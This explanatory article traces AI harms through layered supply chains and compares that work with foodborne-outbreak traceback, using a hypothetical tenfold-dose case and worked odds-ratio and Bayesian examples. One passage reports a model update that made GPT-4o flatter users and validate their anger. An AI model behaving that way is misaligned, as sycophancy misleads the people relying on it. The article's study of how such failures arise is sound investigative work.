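# Tracing AI harms back through layered model supply chains

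## The layers of a deployed AI system and what it means to trace a harm to one

In the study of AI harms, an attribution is a supported finding that some part of an AI system, or a combination of parts, made a difference to an injury or loss. Such findings are hard to reach, partly because one organisation seldom builds a whole system. One company trains a general-purpose model, a second adapts it to a trade, a hospital or bank connects it to its own documents and software, and a fourth organisation may own the computers that run it. Researchers call this an AI supply chain. Upstream means nearer to the chain's origin, and downstream means nearer to the person harmed. A provider supplies a model to other organisations, and the deployer puts the assembled system into use. Public health agencies face a similar problem when they trace contaminated food, which also passes through many businesses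 before anyone falls ill.

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) use as their main example a health care app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. Organisation A develops the large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. Organisation B, the app's developer, trains that model further for medical use, with datasets from two unrelated hospitals, C and D. That makes four contributors, not counting the suppliers of computing power or of A's training data. The paper represents the chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a model or dataset and arrows run from it to whatever was made from it. Many chains are simpler. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) also describes systems that one firm builds in-house and systems that use a model rented from another company. He warns that the firm facing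 the customer, often a small one, may lack the access or the power to fix what goes wrong.

### The parts and who controls them

The base model is a general-purpose model that its provider trained from scratch. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some providers publish the weights, while others keep them private and sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back.

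A fine-tune is the further training of an existing model on new data, or the model that results. An adapter serves the same purpose with less compute by adding a small set of weights to an unchanged base model.

Retrieval data are documents that the system looks up and places in the model's input when it answers. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals judged instructions that a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote with and without drug leaflets to consult. The median score was 79.9 with leaflets and 66.5 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

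Scaffolding is everything the deployer puts around the model: prompts, code, filters and connections to tools such as a patient database. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and people change it more casually than any other part of the scaffolding. The context is the full text that reaches the model in one call, including instructions, retrieved documents and tool results.

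The next layer is the software that serves the model. It loads the weights onto chips, routes requests and turns numerical output into words, and it can alter what a system writes. Hosts often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, the result keeps the original's name while its numerical behaviour changes. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compared five serving frameworks, holding hardware, weight precision and test protocol constant, and concluded that behaviour attributed to a model can be a side effect of the framework serving it.

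In August and September 2025, three serving faults overlapped at the AI company Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), they were a routing error, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler bug. The routing error alone affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, in its worst hour. Users noticed that answers had got worse, but their reports, in Anthropic's words, "didn't point to any single cause".

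The table shows the usual arrangement; individual contracts vary.

| Layer | Who usually makes it | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A large AI company | The provider; anyone with a copy, if the weights are public | The provider; outsiders see the weights only if published, and the training data rarely |
| Fine-tune or adapter | A specialist vendor, or the deployer | Whoever trained it | Its maker; the deployer may have only a description |
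| Retrieval data | The deployer, with documents from many publishers | Anyone with permission to edit the collection | The deployer; users see at most the passages cited |
| System prompt | The deployer, sometimes on top of a provider's own instructions | Each author, for its own text | Each author; users usually not |
| Other scaffolding and tools | The deployer, software vendors, outside tool companies | Each owner, for its own part | Each owner, for its own part |
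| Serving software | The provider or a cloud host | Whoever runs the servers, often without notice | Whoever runs the servers; customers may see only a model name |

Much of the difficulty in tracing harms comes from the last column. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each participant typically sees and controls only what it manages, so nobody sees the whole system. Published weights help, but the code around an open model can stay closed. Even the model's identity can be uncertain. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines how a model offered under one name reaches customers through several hosts with different infrastructure. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without disclosing it. The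 site's operators also cannot verify whether a closed API's output comes from a model alone or from a model combined with hidden routing and tools.

A developer may also be unaware of links upstream of it. In the health-care chain, B knows that it used A's model and the hospitals' data, but it may not know that some of the same records were already in A's training set. Hopkins and colleagues call such links hidden interactions and note that this kind of overlap could make the final model overconfident on those records.

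### A constructed case: the tenfold dose

The following incident is hypothetical. A clinic uses an AI assistant to draft the page of discharge instructions that patients take home. A large AI company provides the base model, which a medical software vendor has fine-tuned on old discharge letters. The clinic adds its drug leaflets and dosing protocols as retrieval data, writes the system prompt, and connects a tool that reads prescriptions from the patient record. A cloud company runs the model.

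A doctor prescribes 0.5 mg a day of a blood thinner, but the patient's instructions list the daily dose as 5 mg. A nurse prints them without noticing the error, and after four days at ten times the intended dose the patient comes back bleeding.

Every layer offers a candidate cause:

- Base model: it tends to lose the leading zero when it rewrites numbers in plain language.
- Fine-tune: most of the vendor's old letters gave this drug at 5 mg, so the model learned to write the common dose.
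- Retrieval data: the clinic never removed an outdated protocol that lists 5 mg as standard.
- System prompt: the clinic told the model to avoid decimals, because patients misread them.
- Other scaffolding and tools: the prescription tool dropped the decimal point, or an update switched off the filter that compares each dose with the record.
- Serving software: the host moved to a lower-precision copy of the model that occasionally garbles a digit.

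The doctor may also have typed the wrong dose, in which case the assistant copied it correctly.

One such assistant was part of the record system at a Dutch academic hospital where *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025. Blinded clinicians gave the two kinds similar total scores, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Medication errors also turn up in tests. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a fine-tuned model that left out every medication instruction for a patient whose doctors had just changed several drugs, including blood thinners.

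### What it means for a component to be a cause

To attribute the bleeding to a component is to make a counterfactual claim: the harm would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, if that component had been different and everything else the same. Let H be the harm, c the actual component, c′ a replacement, and r the rest of the system and its inputs. The component raised the risk relative to c′ if P(H | c, r) > P(H | c′, r), where P(H | c, r) is the probability of the harm given c and r.

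An investigator has to name the replacement, because the result can depend on it. Suppose she deletes the outdated protocol. With nothing to consult, the model may fall back on the 5 mg it learned from old letters, and the protocol appears not to have caused the error. If she instead swaps in the current protocol, which says 0.5 mg, the outdated one appears to be the cause. Both results are correct, but the first test asks whether the error would occur with no protocol, and the second whether it would occur with the current one.

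A second complication is the gap between one incident and many. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates it with a headache. Whether aspirin will help Ann's headache is a question about the effects of causes, and trials can answer it. Whether the aspirin she took made her headache go away is a question about the causes of an effect. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain that the second question is harder because we already know that she took the drug and what the outcome was, and only the relation between them is unknown. Their legal example is a suit by more than three thousand women who said that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it caused theirs. The court held that the first claim was arguable only at the 80 mg dose, and that the two women chosen as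 test cases had not established the second.

The same two steps apply to the discharge assistant. Suppose the vendor's new fine-tune produces dose errors on 3 pages in 1,000, and its predecessor on 1 in 1,000, with comparable patients. The new version clearly raises the rate. For any one error under the new version, the chance that the old version would have avoided it is at least 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds, and could be as high as 1. The figures cannot narrow that range because they do not show whether the old version's errors would have fallen on the same patients. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that even the best possible group data leave a range of possible probabilities. Software investigators have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can sometimes rerun the incident, although a model that picks its words partly at random may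 answer differently each time.

The two kinds of finding can even be opposite. The instruction to avoid decimals might prevent twenty misread doses a year and cause one. It would then be a cause of this patient's bleeding even though it reduced the number of such cases at the clinic.

A causal finding does not determine who is to blame, because legal responsibility also depends on duties, contracts and foresight. The clinic may have had good grounds for its instruction, and the cloud host may have broken its contract by quantising the model even if that had no effect on the dose. In practice, the causal and legal questions get mixed together early because each party has an interest in the causal answer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which the downstream firm blames an upstream update and the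 upstream firm blames bad integration. In the paper's hypothetical hospital, a new version of a voice-to-text model is better overall but worse at a few medical terms in certain accents. The errors enter the patient record, and another company's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, uses the record and starts to miss cases. Hospitals drop the sepsis product, whose maker may not know the voice-to-text supplier exists.

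### Why there may be no single culprit

In the clinic example, two of the candidate causes could be present at once. With the outdated protocol alone, the model follows the doctor's prescription and writes 0.5 mg. With the no-decimals instruction alone, it writes "half a milligram". With both, it uses the whole-number dose in the protocol, 5 mg. Correcting either fault would keep the patient safe, so each fully passes the counterfactual test, and there is no answer to which one "really" caused the error. Conversely, if the tool dropped the decimal point and the fine-tune would have written 5 mg anyway, fixing either fault alone changes nothing, so testing one component at a time identifies neither as a cause. Investigators then have to vary components together and find a numerical way to divide the effect between them.

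Experiments with retrieval show that such combinations do occur. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time on its own and 7.9% of the time when the retrieved passages were safe. In one case a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Those models are now old, and the later evidence is more mixed. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models either no documents, random harmless ones, on-topic ones without the answer, or a set that contained the answer. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer. On-topic documents without it left three models at or below their usual rate of unsafe answers, and raised the rate slightly in Phi-4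 and more clearly in Qwen-2.5. Qwen-2.5 was the third safest of the five without retrieval, but the least safe with on-topic documents that lacked the answer. Someone who looked only at the model's record, or only at the documents' content, would not have predicted that change.

Companies have seen the same problem in their own products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concerns an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their anger. The company's early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have pushed the model toward this behavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its programming assistant in March and April 2026, all in the product around the model. They reached different users on different dates, and their combined effect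 looked like one broad decline. One change, a system prompt line limiting the length of replies, had passed weeks of internal testing but hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

Training mixes contributions more thoroughly than prompting does. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, because several different histories could have produced the same final model and an investigator cannot tell which one did from the model alone. They also trained more than 10,000 small image classifiers to test how upstream choices affect downstream models. Some base models had a fairness constraint, which developers then tried to override or replace by fine-tuning. They could override it, but the stronger the original constraint, the worse the fine-tuned model's trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The base model's constraint also mattered more than the fine-tuner's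 own. The classifiers worked on bird pictures, not medical text, so we can infer little about a discharge assistant from the size of the effect. But the result suggests that an investigator cannot rule out the base model as a source of harm just because its original property is absent from the fine-tuned model.

Ordinary testing is poorly suited to catching any of this. Neumann and Singh reviewed how people audit language models and found that they mainly test either the base model or one component in isolation, or the finished application as a black box. Auditors often don't examine the parts in between or how they affect one another. Neumann and Singh call the build-up of such effects a cascade, and illustrate it with an imagined workplace chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, an outside classifier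 labels the combined text a crisis, and the model writes a crisis response while the company files a formal report. The paper presents an argument and a survey but does not measure how common cascades are. In the clinic, the provider's model could pass every medical benchmark and the clinic could approve a hundred sample pages without anyone trying the no-decimals instruction on a patient whose drug had an outdated protocol.

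## How food investigators trace an outbreak to its source

Food investigators seldom get to examine the food that made people ill. By the time a patient has seen a doctor and a laboratory has identified the bacterium, someone has usually eaten the rest or thrown it away. Investigators have to reconstruct the food's path from patients' memories, laboratory results and shipping records. In the United States, Rapid Response Teams (RRTs) of state and federal officials do much of this work, and the *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025) from the Association of Food and Drug Officials (AFDO) sets out the procedure.

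### From a cluster to a suspect food

An investigation begins with a cluster, which AFDO defines as more people than expected with the same illness in a given place and period. Clusters are common, and some are not caused by a shared food. Officials call a cluster an outbreak once they find something the patients share that explains their illness. When the patients live in several states, the first sign usually comes from PulseNet, a national network of laboratories that compares bacteria from patients to find closely matching strains.

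Investigators then write a case definition, a rule for deciding which patients count as part of the outbreak. *Two multistate outbreaks of a reoccurring Shiga toxin-producing Escherichia coli strain* (Waltenburg, Schwensohn and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule for a 2019 outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure. A case was an infection closely related to the outbreak strain in someone who fell ill between 20 September and 31 December. A looser rule would have included people who caught something else from another food, and their answers about what they ate would have made the shared source harder to identify.

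Interviewers ask patients what they ate in the week before they fell ill and where they bought it. The interview may take place weeks later, and few people remember the brand of lettuce in a salad. Shopping records can supply the missing details. *Product Tracing in Epidemiologic Investigations of Outbreaks* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes a *Salmonella* outbreak in which most patients had eaten Italian-style meats but could not recall the brand. Investigators looked up seven patients' purchases at one retail chain and found that five had bought the same variety pack, and the ultimate source was the pepper on the meat.

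Investigators suspect a food when patients report eating it more often than healthy people do. Smith and colleagues warn that chance, bias, or another food eaten at the same meal may explain the difference. The comparison can also miss the true source. In 1995, fewer than 35% of patients in an outbreak in Oregon and British Columbia remembered eating alfalfa sprouts. Investigators suspected sprouts anyway, and found a batch of seed that had gone only to growers in those two places.

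### Following the records upstream

Tracing one or two foods back from a single shop or restaurant can take 8 to 24 hours of work, so investigators must choose which cases to pursue. *An Overview of Traceback Investigations and Three Case Studies of Recent Outbreaks* (Irvin, Viazis and colleagues, 2021) lists what officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) look for. The patient's bacteria should closely match the outbreak strain, and the food history should be reliable. Ideally, the patient ate the suspect food only once, on a date confirmed by a receipt or shopper card. The best starting point is a subcluster, a group of unrelated patients who ate or shopped at the same place. Investigators also prefer places with different suppliers, such as an independent Mexican restaurant and a fast-food chain, because a shared source is then unlikely to be a coincidence.

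Next, they set a timeframe of interest, the period in which contaminated food could have moved through the supply chain. It depends on the food's shelf life and on how fast each business sells its stock. AFDO suggests collecting the shop's or restaurant's records from two weeks before the earliest exposure. The frequency of deliveries there helps investigators set the period for suppliers further upstream.

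At each level, investigators collect invoices, shipping documents, inventories and lot codes, which identify batches, and try to match what came in with what went out. AFDO also advises them to interview several employees, because the date on an invoice may not be the date of delivery and staff may not use the oldest stock first. They should finish analysing one level before moving to the next. If a firm's records have gaps, its supplier's copies may fill them.

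In an example from Irvin and colleagues, a customer ate chopped romaine lettuce at a steak house on 18 May. Neither the restaurant nor its distributor could tell which lots were in the kitchen that day, so investigators used delivery dates and stock rotation to narrow the candidates to three shipments. They traced those to a processor, and then to one farm that had sourced lettuce from three ranches. An outbreak investigation compares several such paths, called traceback legs.

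Investigators look for convergence, a point in the supply chain that several legs share. It may be a building, a field, a water source or a whole growing region. Its value as evidence depends on where it occurs. If three restaurants all buy from one distribution centre, their legs will meet there, and probably at the same farms beyond it, whether or not the lettuce is to blame. The centre may only pass along unopened boxes. If the restaurants use three different distributors and the legs meet only at one farm, the case against that farm is much stronger.

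Investigators can clear a suspected food when its supply chains don't lead back to a common source. In 2008, early studies of a large *Salmonella* outbreak found that patients had eaten raw tomatoes unusually often. On 7 June the FDA warned the public against several kinds, but people kept falling ill. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* (Mody, Greene and colleagues, 2011) reports that the suspected tomatoes did not come from a common region or distributor. At one Texas restaurant, 46 of 47 patients had eaten raw tomatoes, but 45 had also eaten raw jalapeño peppers, often in the same salsa. Of 40 diners who stayed well, 29 had eaten the tomatoes but only 16 had eaten the peppers. After accounting for the peppers, investigators found no separate association between the tomatoes and illness. A second restaurant chain with sick customers made its salsa from canned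 tomatoes and raw jalapeños. Investigators later found the outbreak strain in jalapeños at an importer, and in serrano peppers and irrigation water at a Mexican farm that also grew jalapeños.

However, one traceback leg that doesn't fit is not enough to rule out a food, because a patient may have named the wrong meal or a shop may have kept bad records. Smith and colleagues give no cut-off, but they advise investigators to consider other explanations when there are many inconsistencies.

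### Three kinds of evidence

Marshall, Hexemer and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons Learned from a Decade of Investigations of Shiga Toxin–Producing Escherichia coli*, sort the evidence into three kinds. Epidemiological evidence compares patients with other people by what they ate and where. Laboratory evidence is a match between the patients' bacteria and bacteria in a food or its surroundings. Traceback evidence consists of records that lead from at least two separate points of sale to a common source. They counted a food in a multistate outbreak as suspected if one kind of evidence implicated it and confirmed if two or more did. The food was confirmed in only 18 of the 40 outbreaks linked to leafy greens in the United States and Canada between 2009 and 2018.

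Interviews alone can mislead, as they did with tomatoes in 2008. Records alone can mislead too, because investigators can trace any food to a supplier, whether or not it made people ill. But each kind of evidence can make up for what another lacks. *Bi-national outbreak of Salmonella Newport infections linked to onions* (McCormic, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an outbreak that made 1,127 people ill in the United States in 2020. Early interviews could not rule out tomatoes, onions, cilantro, peppers or leafy greens. Investigators then traced red onions from ten points of sale to a single grower in California. Nine of the ten had used the same distributor, which weakens the finding, but the tenth had not, and Canadian investigators separately traced onions to the same grower. The grower recalled its onions even though nobody had found the outbreak strain there.

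### The romaine outbreaks of 2018 and 2019

In the autumns of 2018 and 2019, closely related strains of *E. coli* O157:H7 caused two outbreaks across the United States (Waltenburg et al.).

| | Autumn 2018 | Autumn 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 62 | 172 |
| Patients who had eaten romaine in the week before illness | 30 of 36 (83%) | 95 of 114 (83%) |
| Healthy people who had eaten it in a week, from an earlier survey | 47% | 47% |
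| Points of sale traced | 6 | 15 |
| Farms that may have supplied them | 17 | 13 in California, 3 in Mexico |

To judge whether 83% is surprising, investigators use the binomial distribution. If each of 36 people had a 47% chance of eating romaine in a given week, the probability that 30 or more did so would be

P(X ≥ 30) = Σ C(36, k) × 0.47ᵏ × 0.53³⁶⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 30 to 36,

which is less than 1 in 100,000. The comparison survey dated from 2006–2007, and romaine had become more popular since. But even if the true rate had risen to 60%, the probability would be only about 1 in 400. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, though the calculation cannot rule out some other food that people eat with romaine. In 2018 investigators also suspected hummus until further interviews ruled it out.

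Investigators could not tell from the interviews where the lettuce came from. On 20 November 2018, federal agencies told the whole country to avoid romaine. Six days later, they used traceback to narrow the warning to certain California growing regions, and by 13 December they had narrowed it to particular counties. Investigators also found the outbreak strain in the sediment of a reservoir on one farm, but not in more than 150 other samples from three farms. Irvin and colleagues report that the ranch with the reservoir had supplied only two of the six points of sale, and no single grower or processor could account for every case.

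Product testing helped more in 2019. Five patients in Maryland had eaten the same brand of salad bowl from the same retail chain, and one still had an unopened bowl. Its romaine contained the outbreak strain, as did the romaine in an unopened salad of another brand from a patient's home in Wisconsin. Both labels named California's Salinas Valley as the growing region. Investigators traced the two salads to a common farm but not to a common ranch, and again no single grower's lettuce could account for the whole outbreak. They found the strain in cattle dung and soil less than two miles from one traced farm, but could not determine how it had reached the lettuce.

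That same season, investigators made a planned return visit to the 2018 farm and found the recurring strain in cattle dung and a water trough next door. Neither the interviews nor the supply records connected the farm to any of the 2019 patients, though a laboratory match alone would have made it a prime suspect for the new outbreak.

### How traces fail

Investigators sometimes cannot trace an outbreak past the first business. *Barriers to Trace-back in a Salad-associated EHEC Outbreak, Sweden, June 2013* (Edelstein, Sundborger et al., 2014) describes an outbreak at a hotel where investigators had invoices for every vegetable the hotel had bought. The invoices were of little use because the kitchen had not recorded what went into its mixed green salads and had thrown out the leftovers.

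In a 2016 outbreak in Britain, the gap in the records was one step further up the supply chain. *National outbreak of Shiga toxin-producing Escherichia coli O157:H7* (Gobin, Hawker and colleagues, 2018) covers 165 cases and reports that one wholesaler, Distributor B, had supplied 17 catering businesses where patients had eaten. Distributor B bought its mixed leaves from three producers but kept no record of where each incoming batch went, so investigators could not trace a plate of salad back to a single producer.

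They worked around the gap by comparing 43 places where patients had eaten with 43 similar places that had no known cases. One producer, Supplier A, had supplied 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. The strain's genetics suggested a Mediterranean origin, and a model based on the dates of illness suggested that contaminated leaves had reached Supplier A between 6 and 14 June. The most likely source was red batavia, a type of lettuce, from Italy. But more than ten Italian producers could have grown the leaves delivered in that period, and tests did not find the outbreak strain in any of the 191 samples in Britain or 51 in Italy. Supplier A stopped using Italian leaves on 30 June. Cases had already peaked between 18 and 20 June, so it is hard to tell how much the withdrawal helped, and the team never confirmed the source.

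Mixing produce from different sources also makes an outbreak harder to trace, even where records exist. A bag of romaine may combine leaves from several farms. In an earlier outbreak in spring 2018, a restaurant chain had kept no lot codes, and one part of the trace grew to include about 12 production lots totaling 1.8 million pounds. *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Anatum Infections Linked to Imported Hot Peppers* describes a 2016 outbreak in which suppliers had mixed, repacked and resold the peppers so often that the FDA could not identify a source farm.

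Records can also point to the wrong source. When blueberries caused an outbreak in Minnesota, investigators assumed that the shop had sold its oldest stock first, so they used its invoices to trace the berries to Grower A. Product numbers from shopper-card data led them to recheck, and further records at the shop showed that the berries had come from Grower B.

Delays also make an outbreak harder to trace. In the three romaine outbreaks, Irvin and colleagues found that investigators could map a product's supply chain within 24 hours if they had its lot code, but needed 5 to 25 days if they did not. The FDA's food traceability rule should shorten that delay. Leafy greens last 12 to 16 days, while the median gap between the first illness and the start of an investigation was 22 days in Marshall and colleagues' review. By the time investigators identify a farm, its fields are often fallow. At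 the onion grower in 2020, harvesting and packing had ended for the season, and none of the 113 samples from its fields, the irrigation system and storage sites along the supply chain contained the outbreak strain.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Much of this procedure carries over to AI. Someone investigating wrong doses in patient leaflets would also need a case definition, reliable histories and a comparison with systems that caused no harm. A version number would serve the same purpose as a lot code. The warning about shared distributors is especially relevant because many AI products run on the same few base models, so several harmful systems may share one simply because it is popular. Investigators could apply the British team's remedy by counting how many comparable systems without the problem also use that model.

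AI investigators have one large advantage over food investigators. Two heads of lettuce from the same field can differ, so a clean sample proves little about the one a patient ate. Copies of a model's weights are identical, and an investigator can run a copy thousands of times without using it up, provided somebody kept one. But the provider may have withdrawn the model, and if a clinic has overwritten its documents and logs, she is no better off than the investigators at the Swedish hotel. Training also mixes data sources more thoroughly than a salad packer mixes lettuce.

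Food investigators get the most help from the outbreak strain, which links patients to one another and sometimes to a farm. The comparison with AI harms is weakest here because a wrong dose from an AI system carries no such marker, so identical errors at two clinics may have unrelated causes.

An AI error may also have no single source equivalent to a contaminated ingredient. In the tenfold-dose case, one possible explanation was an outdated protocol combined with an instruction to avoid decimals, neither of which caused the error alone. Suppose 200 clinics use that protocol and ten of them also use the instruction. All the errors occur at those ten, and tracebacks from them lead to both the protocol and the instruction. Investigators who test either one alone find nothing wrong, and the protocol's publisher can truthfully say that the other 190 clinics have used it without error.

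## Finding a common source across many AI incidents

A fault in a base model or fine-tune can harm people at dozens of organisations, each of which sees only its own incident. A discharge page with ten times the prescribed dose looks like a local accident to a single clinic. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers may each have some of the warning signs.

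An investigator who collects cases from many clinics can look for what the affected systems share and unaffected systems lack. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. It requires a case definition, a list of components for each deployment, and a comparison group of similar deployments without the failure.

### Cases, components and comparisons

Suppose she defines a case as a clinic whose AI assistant, between 1 March and 30 April, wrote patient instructions with ten times the prescribed dose of any drug, even though the prescription in the patient record was correct. The last condition excludes clinics where a doctor typed the wrong dose. The definition doesn't name a model or supplier, because if it did, all the cases would share that model or supplier by definition.

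A definition used to group AI incidents needs to describe the failure as well as the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites two crashes that involved the same type of self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. One followed unexpected braking and the other followed a misread stop sign, so a definition based on injuries alone would have grouped two different faults together.

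She must also decide what to count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template for such questions. It specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. They tried it on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive built largely from news reports, produced 12 matching records for 2025. Some concerned one person and others very large groups, and the estimated number of harmful conversations behind the 12 records ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Sidhu and colleagues list counting harm from one model across many deployments as an unsolved problem.

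The deployment is the sensible unit to count when tracing incidents to a supplier. A clinic that printed 500 bad pages has one set of components, and counting it 500 times would exaggerate the evidence against each component. For the same reason, a hospital group that runs one assistant at 20 sites should count once.

The component list should include versions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group incidents caused by the same system. Lists get longer for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report on an agent's security should contain, including memory, permissions, tools, connected agents and supply-chain dependencies. Testing more components also produces more false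 leads. If an investigator tests 100 harmless components at the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear linked to the failure by chance, so she should check any apparent link against new cases.

The comparison clinics should have used AI assistants for similar patients in the same months, checked for dose errors, and found none. A clinic that never checked may have the same fault without knowing it. The investigator should also avoid recruiting these clinics from one supplier's customer list, because that supplier's model would then look common among unaffected clinics and its role in the errors would be harder to see.

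### A worked example

Suppose an investigator finds 40 affected clinics and recruits 100 others for comparison (the numbers are invented). Many of these clinics use a base model, B, and some of those use F, a medical fine-tune of B.

| Assistant runs on | Affected clinics | Comparison clinics |
|---|---|---|
| B with F | 34 | 10 |
| B without F | 2 | 40 |
| Other models | 4 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 100 |

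These figures can't show what share of all clinics had errors, because the investigator chose how many clinics of each kind to include. They do allow an odds ratio, which divides the odds that an affected clinic uses a component by the same odds for a comparison clinic. A ratio of 1 means no association. For B, with or without F, it is

(36/4) ÷ (50/50) = 9.

On that figure alone, B looks like the source. But most of the affected clinics that use B also use F. If the investigator sets aside every clinic with F and compares B with other models, she gets

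(2/4) ÷ (40/50) = 0.625.

B without F is therefore slightly less common among affected clinics than among the others. Only six cases remain in this comparison, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6, so B could still carry a modest risk of its own. Among clinics that use B, the odds ratio for F is

(34/2) ÷ (10/40) = 68,

with an interval from about 14 to 330. The association with B came almost entirely from F, much as tomatoes looked guilty in 2008 because people ate them with jalapeños.

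The number 68 does not show that F alone is at fault, because F exists only on B. F's training data might make any model write wrong doses, or B might have a weakness with decimals that does no harm until F's training brings it out. Both explanations predict the same table, so more cases of the same kind would not separate them. Separating them would take an experiment, such as training a different base model on F's data.

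F may also come with other components, such as a standard system prompt that its vendor supplies to every customer. The odds ratio of 68 would then apply to the fine-tune and the prompt together. The investigator may be able to separate the two, because some customers will have written their own prompts and she can compare those customers with the rest.

That variation also lets her detect harmful combinations. She would compare clinics that have both the outdated protocol and the no-decimals instruction with clinics that have only one of them.

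F can account for at most 34 of the 40 cases. The other six need a different explanation, so a careful investigator would examine them separately.

### Ranking the suspects early

Collecting forty cases takes time, and people may be harmed in the meantime. Food researchers have worked on ranking possible sources while an outbreak is still under way. *Locating the Source of Large Scale Outbreaks of Foodborne Disease* (Horn, 2016) starts from a map of the distribution network, the times and places of reported illnesses, and a prior probability for each possible source. Its method lists every source that could have reached all the cases, then ranks those sources. By contrast, investigators who trace a few purchases by hand use only a fraction of the reported cases and consider only whether a supply link exists.

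Bayes' rule gives the general form of such a ranking. If s is a possible source and D is the set of observed cases, then

P(s | D) = P(s) × P(D | s) ÷ Σ P(s′) × P(D | s′),

where the sum runs over all the sources under consideration. The prior, P(s), expresses how plausible the source was before any cases appeared. The likelihood, P(D | s), is the probability of seeing these cases if s were to blame.

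Suppose the first three reports all come from clinics that use B with F. The investigator starts with a 50% probability that the cases have no common source, 40% that B is at fault and 10% that F is. She takes the comparison group's shares as typical, so 10% of clinics use B with F, 40% use B alone and 50% use something else. She also guesses that a faulty component makes an error 20 times as likely. If F is at fault, the probability that any one case comes from a clinic with F is

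(0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.69.

If B is at fault, the probability is 0.19, because clinics that use B alone would produce most of the cases. With no common source, it is 0.10. F was the least likely suspect before the three reports. Cubing each number for the three cases, multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives F a probability of 91%, B 8% and no common source 1%.

The result depends on her guess about the size of the effect. If a faulty component makes errors only five times as likely, F's probability falls to 66% and B's rises to 27%. The ranking also covers only the sources on her list, so a faulty prescription tool that she never thought of gets no probability. The method is no better than the odds ratio at separating F from the combination of F and B. These two explanations predict the same cases, so their relative probabilities stay where her priors put them.

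In simulations, Horn's method found sources faster and more accurately than existing methods, but she had not yet tried it on a real distribution network. Of the 13,352 foodborne outbreaks recorded in the United States from 1998 to 2008, investigators traced only 37% to a single food and pathogen, and fewer than 15% of those to a specific point of contamination.

### Popular models and missing denominators

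When nearly everyone uses the same supplier, finding it behind most incidents is weak evidence that it caused them. In the worked example, half of the comparison clinics use B. If B were harmless, the chance that 36 or more of the 40 affected clinics would use it is about 1 in 10 million. If 90% of all clinics used B instead, the expected number would be 36 of the 40 even if B were harmless. A fault in B that made errors nine times as likely would raise the expected number only to between 39 and 40, and there would be about an 8% chance of seeing 39 or more with a harmless B. A fault in a more popular base model can therefore harm more people and is harder to detect by this method.

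The remedy is to find more deployments on other models, but that is difficult without knowing what deployments exist. A case-control study needs only a fair sample of unaffected systems, not a full count, but nobody keeps a register from which to draw one. Mengesha and colleagues report that for most types of AI harm, figures on deployment and use do not exist or are not public. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) concludes that incident records therefore cannot give the probability of an incident.

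Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies that test them to report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these data to check how much public incident records reveal on their own. They took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database and fitted a statistical model to estimate when the problem was rare, growing or established. The results hardly agreed with those from the mandatory reports, with a kappa of 0.062 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts who read the same public records identified some turning points that the model missed.

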